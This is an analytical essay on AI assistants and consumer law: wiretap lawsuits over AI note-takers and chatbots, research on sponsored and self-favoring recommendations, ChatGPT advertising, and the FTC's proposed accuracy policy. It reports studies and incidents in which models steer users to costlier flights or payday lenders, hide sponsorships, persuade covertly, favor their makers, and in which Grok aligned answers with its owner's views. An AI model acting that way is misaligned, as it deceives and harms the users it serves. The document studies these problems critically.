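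The test is too broad, because almost any cloud company could technically misuse the data it processes. Pearl Cohen's *Google May Be Unlawfully Eavesdropping with AI According to Federal Court* warns that vendors may face liability even if their contracts forbid such use. A capability test therefore gives a careful vendor too little credit unless the vendor can show that its system prevents other uses.

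In the leading example, *Ambriz v. Google*, the original plaintiff alleged that Google's software had listened to his call to Verizon's customer service. A judge dismissed the case in 2024 under an exemption for telephone companies and their agents, but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. In February 2025 she allowed the new version to proceed. Google compared its product to a tape recorder, but its terms allowed it to train AI models on the calls if its business clients agreed. Top Class Actions (2025) reported that the judge thought it would be "illogical" for Google to reserve a right to do something it could not do.

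In other cases, the choice of test may have mattered less. Judge Illston adopted the capability test in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, which concerned an AI system that took a pizza order for Domino's. But the plaintiff also alleged actual use, based on ConverseNow's privacy policy, which mentioned using information to improve its products and advertisements. The judge in *Valencia v. Invoca* also adopted the test and found allegations of actual use, according to *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026).

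All of these were early rulings, in which judges assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The Ninth Circuit was stricter in *Gutierrez v. Converse* (July 2025), a case about a chat feature on the shoe company's website that was decided on evidence. The plaintiff's evidence showed at most that the vendor could read her messages, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains, and she lost because she could not show that the vendor had accessed them in transit. The ruling did not decide between the two tests, but it suggests that a vendor's ability to read messages may be enough to start a lawsuit but not to win one.

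### Lawsuits over AI assistants

None of these suits had reached a verdict at its latest reported step:

| Suit | Product | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambriz v. Google* | Call-center AI | New motion to dismiss, contested in August 2026 |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | Restaurant phone assistant | Allowed to proceed, August 2025 |
| *Valencia v. Invoca* | Call analysis | Allowed to proceed, November 2025 |
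| *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* | AI phone service | Dismissed, January 2026, but plaintiff may refile |
| *Thele v. Google* | Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet | Dismissed, July 2026, with 21 days to refile |
| *In re Otter.AI* | Note-taker | Main claims allowed, others dismissed, August 2026 |
| *Chamberlain v. Granola* | Note-taker | Filed July 2026 |
| *Noel v. Perplexity* | Chatbot | Withdrawn by plaintiff, May 2026 |
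| *Couture v. OpenAI* | Chatbot | Motion to dismiss, August 2026 |
| Google Assistant litigation | Voice assistant | $68 million settlement, final hearing set for October 1, 2026 |

The call-center cases have mostly gone well for plaintiffs in California, but *Lisota* failed on the merits. The plaintiff sued only under the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts communication providers that intercept calls in the ordinary course of business. RingCentral, the provider, sold an "AI-powered business communications platform," and the judge considered transcription and analysis essential to that service. He distinguished the case from ones where companies used intercepted content for targeted advertising. A vendor's federal defense may be stronger if AI analysis is the product rather than a sideline. In August 2026 the *Ambriz* plaintiffs were still arguing that Google could not rely on consent obtained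 through its clients' policies, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026).

In the Gemini case, the plaintiffs alleged that Google had once asked users to opt in to Gemini's features in Gmail, Chat and Meet but later turned them on by default for everyone who did not object. Judge Noel Wise dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs described what Gemini could read rather than what it had read. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) reports that they had noticed no targeted ads, personalized suggestions or other changes in their services. Wen adds that they also lacked standing to seek an order against Google, partly because they could turn the feature off.

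This ruling is a serious problem for users of cloud-based assistants. They cannot see what a model on the vendor's servers has read, and they cannot get the vendor's internal records until a judge lets the case go forward. The better a company hides a data flow, the harder it is for users to allege a concrete injury. An opt-out setting also helps the company, even if most users never knew about it.

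AI note-takers leave better evidence because they produce a transcript. Otter's software records and transcribes online meetings. Participants alleged that Otter had not obtained everyone's consent and had used the recordings to train its models. Otter replied that it only provided a service to the meeting's host. Judge Eumi Lee let the main wiretap claims and a claim under Illinois's biometric privacy law proceed. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes. The judge also accepted that secret recording, transcription and retention could injure them. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several privacy claims, some because the plaintiffs had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy (Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed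 In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026)). She let the plaintiffs amend their complaint.

Many note-takers join a meeting as a visible participant, but Granola captures the sound from its user's computer, which makes it harder for other people to notice. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) reports that Granola's website advertised that "Other people in the room won't know it's there." The plaintiff never used Granola or accepted its terms, so the company cannot easily argue that she agreed to the recording. However, the person who ran the software presumably consented, and that may be enough under the federal act. Consent is not a defense if the purpose of the interception was criminal or tortious, but Barnes & Thornburg, in *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*, doubts that this exception will save the claim.

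Even a written record of consent can be unreliable. Farley and Saladrigas describe two California suits over AI tools that record medical appointments, in which patients allege that the tools' notes included false statements that the patients had agreed to the recording.

The suits against chatbot companies concern advertising. David Noel alleged that tracking code from Meta and Google on Perplexity's site sent them transcripts of his conversations about his finances. The code allegedly did this even in "Incognito" mode, which told users only that their threads would not be saved to their history and would expire after 24 hours. If so, Perplexity told users how long it kept conversations but hid who else received them. Naming Meta and Google also helped Noel with the party rule, since he had not knowingly written to either of them. But he withdrew the suit a month after filing it, before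 any defendant had answered, so no court has tested his allegations. PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026) notes that he is free to refile.

Amargo Couture made similar allegations about ChatGPT in May 2026. Tracking code on the ChatGPT website allegedly sent Meta and Google the topics of her conversations, along with her email address (PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims*). OpenAI argues that this is ordinary web analytics and that she consented by accepting its terms and privacy policy. It also points out that she used Facebook and Google, whose policies describe such tracking, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026). The last argument would require users to combine three companies' policies to work out what happens to a question they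 type into ChatGPT, which is a lot to expect. In September, other users sued OpenAI, alleging that reviewers at outside companies had read millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

AI browsers could collect much more data than chatbots, but the main court order so far protects a website rather than the browser's users. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction that blocked the agents in Perplexity's Comet browser from password-protected parts of Amazon's store, and Perplexity appealed. The order concerned unauthorized access to Amazon's site, so it does not settle what Comet may do with its users' browsing data.

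Lawsuits over voice assistants have produced the largest payments to users. Google Assistant is supposed to start recording when someone says a phrase such as "Hey Google." Users alleged that it also recorded private conversations by mistake, and that Google used the recordings for advertising. Google denied this but agreed to pay $68 million, and a judge gave preliminary approval in March 2026. *Google Assistant $68M Settlement* (Levine, 2026) reported an estimate of about $32 to $80 per device for people who filed claims. Apple had agreed in January 2025 to pay $95 million over similar claims about Siri. Neither settlement establishes that the company broke the law.

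### The "active listening" service that did not listen

Many people suspect that their phones listen to them to choose ads. Cox Media Group, a media and marketing company, told small businesses it could do this. It and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, sold a service called "Active Listening," which supposedly used AI to pick out relevant conversations from smart devices and show ads to people nearby.

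According to the FTC, the service did not use voice data at all. The firms bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. The businesses that bought the ads were therefore the ones allegedly deceived. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each, to compensate Cox's customers. The FTC (2026) announced on August 27 that the orders were final. According to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*, the orders last for 20 years and prohibit false claims about voice data and about whether people have consented to its use.

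The case does not show that any device spied on anyone. But the firms had told customers that the people whose devices they monitored had "opted in" by accepting their apps' terms of service. The FTC rejected this, saying that clicking through mandatory terms is not opt-in consent to such an invasive service. It added that if the service had worked as advertised, collecting voice data this way would have violated Section 5. No court has ruled on that statement, and the FTC did not need it to settle the case. Still, it is a recent and direct warning to any vendor that wants its assistant to listen in people's homes and relies on a license agreement for consent.

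### Why copied data fits the old rules

The rules on copied data need less adjustment for AI assistants than the rest of spyware law does. A regulator can ask the same questions about an AI note-taker as about a Vizio television: what data left the device, who received it, and what they did with it. The answers do not depend much on how a model reasons. Even if an agent chooses unpredictably which files to open, its vendor decides how long to keep the contents, whether to train on them, and who else may see them.

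Plaintiffs have repeatedly used vendors' own terms and marketing as evidence of what happens to user data. If a vendor hides the purpose of a data flow, the FTC is in a better position than the Gemini plaintiffs were, because it can demand internal documents before it brings a case.

Deletion is the part of the old remedy that fits AI assistants worst. Sears could destroy the data it had collected, but according to Barnes & Thornburg, Granola acknowledges in its privacy policy that data cannot be extracted from a model after training. One possible answer is to follow the Avast order, which covered both the data and the algorithms derived from it. For a large AI model, that could mean expensive retraining, which would give a company a strong reason to ask for consent before training.

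## How far assistants favour their vendors and sponsors

Biased advice is harder to prove than a hidden data flow, because any single recommendation may have an innocent explanation. Researchers have therefore tested for it by asking AI models similar questions hundreds or thousands of times. In most advertising experiments, the researchers themselves told the model to favour a sponsor, so the results show how models respond to such an instruction, but not that any vendor has given one. There is much less evidence about products on the market.

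### Where favor can enter

As with the imagined hotel-booking agent, bias can come from a model's training, the ranking of the results it retrieves, or its standing instructions. These instructions, called a "system prompt," may come from the vendor or from a business that builds on the vendor's model. Bias can also come from default tools and partners, if the assistant can book or buy only through certain companies. Before modern chatbots existed, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) warned in *AI loyalty* that a voice assistant might "encourage (or only allow) purchases from a particular vendor" without telling the user. Agents now connect to many outside services, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies tool servers that supply them with advertising.

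Standing instructions are the easiest of the four to test, since anyone with access to a model can write a system prompt. Most of the evidence therefore concerns them.

### Sponsored flights

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* The system prompt encouraged, but did not require, the model to prioritize a few randomly chosen airlines that paid commission. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one that cost about half as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

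Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

A further test separated the user's loss from the company's gain. Wu and colleagues varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000. They then fitted an equation for the log-odds of a sponsored recommendation:

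α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

Here α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is its sensitivity to the user's extra cost, and γ is its sensitivity to the commission. Most models responded to the user's extra cost, but they responded inconsistently to the commission, possibly because models that already favoured the sponsor had little room to favour it more.

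Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest did not reliably stop it from recommending the sponsor. Many models recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still had recommendation rates above 90%. A business that writes "put the customer first" in its system prompt would still need to test how the model behaves.

In another experiment, the user asked to book a flight with a specific airline that was not a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in more than 80% of trials. When models mentioned the alternative, they concealed its price 21% of the time on average and the sponsorship 65% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about cost, duration or stopovers. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it failed to disclose the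 sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

When a user asked for help with a math problem, every model solved it despite the sponsorship, although Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a sponsored study service in 47% of its responses. GPT-5.1 never promoted it. In another test, the system prompt told models to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. The most troubling result was that every model tested except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended these lenders to users in financial distress at least 60% of the time.

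In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. Both OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 100 trials. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored flight recommendations fell to 1% for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI models. But users have to know to ask, and the researchers did not expect comparison shopping to solve the problem with loans.

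The replication also shows that these measurements are fragile. The first attempt put the rate of sponsored recommendations at only 4.7%, because the grading model used up its output limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. In the replication, GPT-4o chose the sponsored flight 45% of the time. Maier and colleagues calculate that the figure was about 71% in the original study, and they suspect that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime.

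### Whether people notice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied the effect on shoppers in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

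| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

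Accuracy is the share of products a participant identified as promoted that were sponsored, and it counts as zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias when the chatbot tried to persuade them without labels.

A chatbot that only listed sponsored books first did not lead people to choose them more often than a search engine that did the same, by a statistically significant margin, so the persuasion mattered much more than the chat format. Warnings and labels did not significantly reduce sponsored choices either, which is a problem for any remedy that relies on disclosure.

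The models seldom invented facts about the books, so checking the transcripts for false statements would have missed most of the persuasion. They wrote longer, warmer descriptions of sponsored titles and added caveats to the others or described them flatly. Conversations in which they played down the alternatives were the most likely to end with a sponsored choice, although this is only a correlation.

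It is less clear that the readers were worse off. Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead of the book, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept them fell by about five percentage points. A flight at twice the price is plainly a worse deal, but a sponsored novel may be just as enjoyable as an unsponsored one.

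An earlier experiment with 179 people suggests that satisfaction is a poor test of whether an assistant is loyal. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that participants struggled to detect ads in a chatbot's answers and rated the answers with unlabeled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive.

### How models treat their own makers

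A model might also favor its vendor without being told to. Finke and Casper (2026) tested this in *Corporate Loyalty* by asking 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 types of question, such as whether the story was accurate or how it reflected on the company. Other AI models scored how favorable each answer was.

Finke and Casper measured whether a company's models were especially favorable to that company, after adjusting for how favorable each model was in general and how damaging each story was. A score of 1 would mean that the models gave entirely favorable answers about their own maker and entirely unfavorable ones about the rest. The scores were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI, and all four were very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers found no evidence of favoritism by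 models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

These effects are mostly small, and a user probably would not notice them in one conversation. They are still closer to evidence about real products than the flight experiments are, because nobody told the models to protect their makers. But the researchers queried the models through a programming interface, and consumer apps may behave differently.

The experiment does not show where the bias came from. A company could have trained it deliberately or introduced it by accident, for instance by training on employees' flattering descriptions of their employer. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could develop the tendency on its own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models preferred whichever company matched the identity the researchers had assigned them. When told that they were Kingo, a fictional model, they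 preferred its fictional maker, Ramp AI. A vendor might therefore create some bias unintentionally just by telling an assistant who made it.

The newest model from each of the four companies was the least biased. This could mean that vendors are improving, but newer models are also better at recognizing tests. *Value Leakage* (2026) also found mixed results when models saw a post that tagged a company and then estimated the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the post tagged Anthropic, GPT-5.5's did not change when the post tagged OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google.

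### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 for users of its Free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go. OpenAI said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that the ads would help pay for these plans. Free users could turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages. By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

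The company says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* describes how it separates the two:

1. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads, while a language model nominates candidates.
2. Filters check whether each ad is relevant and allowed.
3. An auction sets the placement and the price.
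4. A different model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the answer.

Although the conversation therefore affects the ads, OpenAI says they do not affect ChatGPT's answers. In the flight experiments, by contrast, the model that gave the advice also had information about who the sponsors were. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found that official documents for ChatGPT and other major assistants generally describe clearly labeled ads. Because these ads are labeled, they are not a hidden objective, even if some users dislike them.

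Critics doubt that the separation will last or that outsiders can check it. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) thought the first ads looked harmless but noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new "formats, objectives and buying models." OpenAI introduced a new visual format in October, according to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *OpenAI's New Business Model* that users cannot tell whether training has subtly biased the answers toward some products, because they have no access to the training data or process.

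Running the ads on separate software stops the answering model from reading them, which is the simplest way they could influence its answers, but does little to rule out influence through training. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is reassuring about how users feel, but Tang's participants also liked the answers with ads until they learned what was in them. None of the experiments above tested ChatGPT with its advertising system running, so they neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's claim.

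### Alexa for Shopping

Amazon's shopping agent gives the company a more direct conflict of interest, because Amazon sells products, charges other sellers and carries advertising. One of the agent's predecessors, "Buy for Me," appeared in April 2025. It could go to other websites and buy products that Amazon did not stock, while the customer stayed in Amazon's app. This gave shoppers more choice, but Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that it also kept them in the app and let Amazon collect data on what they bought from its competitors. Amazon later added these abilities to Alexa for Shopping.

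Testing whether Amazon acts on this motive would require sending the agent many similar requests and comparing its choices with the alternatives on price, rating and delivery time. Even then, a preference for Amazon's own products might reflect faster delivery or easier returns, which many customers want.

### Grok and Elon Musk's posts

The clearest incidents in a commercial product involve Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and they concern politics more than shopping. In July 2025, users who asked Grok 4 for its opinion on Israel and Gaza saw it search for Musk's posts on X before it answered. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own but could identify xAI as its maker, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said to align its answer with theirs. The company changed the system prompt to stop this.

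If xAI's account is right, nobody had told Grok to search for the views of its owner, Elon Musk. The account is plausible because an assigned identity strongly affected other models' preferences. Users discovered the behavior because Grok displayed its searches. If Grok had learned Musk's views in training, it could have repeated them without a visible search.

Finke and Casper later gave a newer model, Grok 4.3, a blog post about the incident and asked how a reader should change their dealings with xAI. Its answer was "No changes needed," with praise for the company's transparency and speed. Finke and Casper chose this answer as an extreme example, so it is not typical of Grok's answers.

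For an earlier incident, Finke and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, that someone had changed Grok's system prompt to exclude sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Babuschkin blamed an employee who had not asked for approval, and xAI reversed the change. The incident shows that one person can introduce favoritism into a widely used assistant with a line of text, whether or not the company wants it.

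### Forty cents per purchase

Commercial steering could be much harder to notice. Suppose an assistant handles a million purchases and steers 5% of them to an option that costs $8 more. Customers then pay an extra $400,000 in total, an average of 40 cents per purchase. The vendor might gain less than that, since it may receive only a commission from the seller.

Few of those customers would realize what had happened, because an $8 difference is easy to attribute to better quality or faster delivery. They also may not see the options the assistant passed over. In the replication, by contrast, the sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the alternatives $500 to $700, so anyone who compared prices would have seen the difference.

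A class action could combine the $8 claims, but 95% of the purchases in this example involved no steering, and the customers who were steered could not easily tell. The vendor might be able to identify them if it recorded which options the assistant considered and why it chose one. But as the Gemini plaintiffs found, a judge may dismiss a case before users can obtain the records they need to support it.

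## Undisclosed objectives as deception

Customers who each lose $8 to a biased assistant can rarely prove it, but the FTC could allege, without tracing every purchase, that the vendor misled all its users about what the assistant was designed to do. The agency proposed a theory of this kind on July 1, 2026, in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Under the statement, a company may be deceiving people if it deliberately steers an AI system toward an aim they would not expect and does not clearly tell them.

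The FTC took comments on the draft until July 31. In mid-August, its list of public statements still showed only the proposed version. A final version would tell companies how the agency intends to apply the deception test it has used since 1983, but it would not create new legal duties.

The FTC's examples concern ideology and state anti-discrimination law. Extending the statement's reasoning to an assistant that favors its vendor's products or paying partners is an inference, and the FTC has not endorsed it.

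### The FTC's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. AI companies represent, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. The FTC cites slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket."
2. Users reasonably rely on this. They consult AI about health, money and relationships, and one developer found that they accept answers without checking them more than 90% of the time.
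3. The company deliberately steers the system toward some other aim.
4. It does not clearly tell users.
5. The aim matters to them.

The FTC's earlier AI cases, such as the one over DoNotPay's advertised "robot lawyer," mostly concerned what a product could do. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that the new theory concerns a product's objectives. A system could perform well on every benchmark and still be deceptive if it pursued a hidden aim.

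The FTC accepts that AI systems usually pursue several aims at once and that users often expect this. It also considers a vendor's motive for altering answers irrelevant, whether the vendor acts out of conviction or to please politicians, avoid bad publicity or comply with a state law.

The FTC does not treat a model's "hallucinations," or false answers caused by technical limits, as violations in themselves. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that the agency is concerned with deliberate design choices. If a travel assistant overlooks a cheaper hotel because it misread a web page, that is an error, but if its vendor told it to leave out cheaper hotels, that is steering. The user sees the same list either way, so the FTC would need evidence from inside the company to tell which occurred.

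A company can avoid liability by disclosing the aim, but the standard is demanding. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), a disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough, and a single notice that the company later moved into the fine print probably wouldn't be either. The more an aim departs from what users expect, the more visible and persistent the disclosure must be. Sears had to show its notice once, before installation, but an assistant's vendor might have to repeat its notice wherever the aim affects an answer, for instance beside each hotel that pays a commission. The FTC gives few details about what would be adequate.

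### The executive order and Colorado's law

The statement has a political origin. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models." The FTC's announcement (2026) quoted Chairman Andrew Ferguson asking the public about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends." He said the comments would help the agency write a policy to advance the president's goal of American dominance in AI. The FTC's two commissioners, both Republicans, approved the draft.

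The FTC singled out Colorado, whose AI law can make companies liable for discriminatory outcomes. It argued that a company might suppress correct results to avoid this liability, and that users would not expect it to. A state law that required such deception would conflict with Section 5, so federal law would override it. Colorado had replaced its original AI act in May. The FTC's draft mentions the revision, but IAPP's *A View from DC* reports that the broad duty the agency described came from the repealed version.

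The claim to override state law is the weakest part of the draft. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), hosted by the policy group TechFreedom, gives the simplest reason, which is that a company could adjust its system to comply with Colorado's law and tell users it had done so. By the FTC's own reasoning, the company would then deceive nobody, so there would be no conflict. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) adds that only Congress can displace such state laws, and that its attempts have failed. EPIC also argues that algorithmic discrimination is itself an unfair practice under Section 5, which would mean the FTC was discouraging companies from preventing a violation.

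The FTC could drop this claim and keep the rest of its theory. The deception argument does not depend on anything in Colorado.

### Objections to the premises

Sayyed doubts that companies have made the promise the FTC attributes to them. He regards slogans like "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery, vague praise that ordinary buyers do not take literally. The FTC can rely on an advertisement alone to find an implied claim only if the claim is reasonably clear from it. Otherwise the FTC needs evidence of how people understood the advertisement, such as a survey, and Sayyed thinks it would need this for each company.

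AI companies' slogans also differ. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint filing by those two digital rights groups and EFF, compares xAI's promise of "unfiltered answers" with Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure." Companies compete on these differences, so it is hard to argue that they all made the same promise.

The evidence about users is thin too. The 90% figure suggests that people rely on AI answers but, as Sayyed notes, not what they believe about the aims of training. The three groups observe that the FTC cited no survey or complaint data about these expectations. EPIC and the ACLU (2026) think the FTC has the expectations backward, because people assume that companies obey the law, including laws against discrimination. EPIC cites a poll in which 75% of respondents supported making companies prove that AI used to make decisions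 about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The poll measures what people want, which is not quite the same as what they expect, but the FTC has no better evidence for its own view.

The three groups also raise a more basic objection about accuracy. The FTC's draft seems to assume that a company starts with a neutral model and then distorts it, but the groups reply that no such model exists. A model is of little practical use after its initial training on text, so developers have to teach it how to answer questions and which kinds of answer to prefer. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm's critique, likewise argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build these systems.

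Some adjustments make a system more accurate. The ACLU gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting for this would have steered the output toward the employer's actual goal.

This objection is strong against a general standard of accuracy but weaker against specific claims. Sayyed points out that a question about someone's marriage has no single best answer, while a factual question can have a correct one. He would limit the theory to things an outsider can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided off-limits data.

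The FTC has little proof that companies are secretly distorting facts. According to Sayyed, its main evidence is one news story about remarks by an Anthropic employee. He suggests that the agency first use its power to demand information from companies. He also thinks the agency assumes too readily that hidden aims matter to users, since its own policy calls for "special caution" with some implied claims.

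The remaining objections are based on the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about what to display as protected expression. The ACLU argues that choosing what a model should and should not write can be similar, though Sayyed notes that the Court has not decided this. In its own comment, TechFreedom (2026) says that the FTC has long policed commercial speech, which receives less protection, but that the agency has not explained how it could use the same power here.

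Requiring disclosure does not fully solve the constitutional problem. The government can generally make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. The three groups think that making a company announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy would be closer to forcing it to confess a belief. They suggest that a law requiring companies to publish their system prompts might survive, because those texts already exist and nobody has to characterize them. Such a law would expose a preference for certain hotels if the vendor had written it into the prompt, but not if the preference came from training or from the ranking of search results.

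### The case for the theory

Most of these critics object to the FTC's evidence, its politics or its remedy, but do not deny that a company can deceive people about a product's purpose. Sayyed calls the underlying concern genuine and agrees with the FTC that AI is not exempt from Section 5, that motive is irrelevant and that buried disclaimers are inadequate. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people now use them for financial, legal and medical guidance.

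The deception theory also suits AI assistants in that users cannot inspect a model's training or the instructions on a vendor's server, so they depend on the vendor to tell them about any unusual aim. Under this theory, the FTC would not prohibit the aim itself. A company could offer an assistant that promotes its own products or has a political outlook, as long as users knew about it.

The FTC would have a much stronger case if it adopted Sayyed's limits, which require a specific promise, evidence that users understood it that way, and a verifiable departure from it. How much this matters depends on what the vendor is hiding.

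### A hidden commission

Suppose a travel company advertises an assistant that "finds the best flight for you," but uses the system prompt to instruct the model to favor airlines that pay commission, as in the flight experiments. Every premise is fairly easy to establish. The company made a specific promise, wrote the instruction deliberately and did not disclose it. Few people would expect the best flight to cost twice as much as a similar alternative, and the FTC already treats information about cost as material.

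The draft's wording is broad enough to cover undisclosed commissions. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the FTC refers to "objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect." A commission is also easier to regulate than an ideology. Comparing two fares doesn't require a theory of neutral AI, and a company could hardly argue that a factual statement like "this airline pays us" forces it to profess a belief.

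The FTC has older guidance on paid recommendations, the Endorsement Guides, which it last revised in 2023. Under the Guides, a seller and an endorser must clearly and conspicuously disclose a "material connection" between them, such as payment, if it could affect how much weight people give the endorsement and the audience would not reasonably expect it. The Guides are best known for requiring influencers to say when a company has paid them. Like the proposed statement, they explain how the FTC interprets Section 5 and are not binding law.

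The Guides cover endorsements, which are promotional messages that people are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. If an airline pays an independent travel assistant to recommend its flights, the recommendation fits this definition reasonably well. Users would think they were getting the assistant's assessment, and they would give it less weight if they knew about the payment. The model's lack of opinions should not matter much, because the 2023 version covers endorsers that only appear to be a person or an organization. The company behind the assistant could also count as the endorser.

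The FTC's Endorsement Guides fit less well when a vendor's assistant recommends the vendor's own products. If Alexa for Shopping suggested an Amazon-brand cable, the advertiser and the apparent endorser would be the same company, and many shoppers would expect a store to promote its own goods. The FTC would have a better argument if the vendor had presented its assistant as impartial, but then it could bring an ordinary deception claim without the Guides. It brought such a claim in 2020 against LendEDU, a loan comparison website that allegedly called its rankings objective while selling higher positions to lenders.

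The bookshop experiment suggests that disclosure might change little for the user. A travel company could end the deception with a clear label and still sell almost as many expensive flights.

### A political slant

The FTC's main concern is political bias, but its deception theory is harder to apply to bias than to undisclosed commissions. To prove that a model trained to be slightly more sympathetic to one party is deceptive, the agency would have to decide how sympathetic a neutral model would be. The three digital rights groups compare this to an agency telling newspapers either to change their editorial practices or to print a prominent notice that they put ideology ahead of accuracy. They warn that a future FTC could use the same power against answers about vaccines or climate science.

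The system prompt change that told Grok to exclude sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump would make a better case, because xAI has marketed Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers." Sayyed considers "truth-seeking" to be puffery. But "unfiltered" is closer to a factual claim, and an instruction to filter out certain sources contradicts it. A regulator could establish this without deciding whether Musk or Trump had spread misinformation. The regulator would still have to show that users took "unfiltered" literally, and xAI would point out that it had not approved the change and had reversed it.

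### A safety refusal

An assistant that refuses to help write malware also puts another aim ahead of the user's. In a footnote, the FTC exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment clearly does not protect and limits imposed for cybersecurity. Sayyed objects that the agency made these exemptions without applying its own test. Safety limits and ideological aims both steer the user away from a goal, so the FTC should require disclosure of both unless it has evidence that people expect one and not the other.

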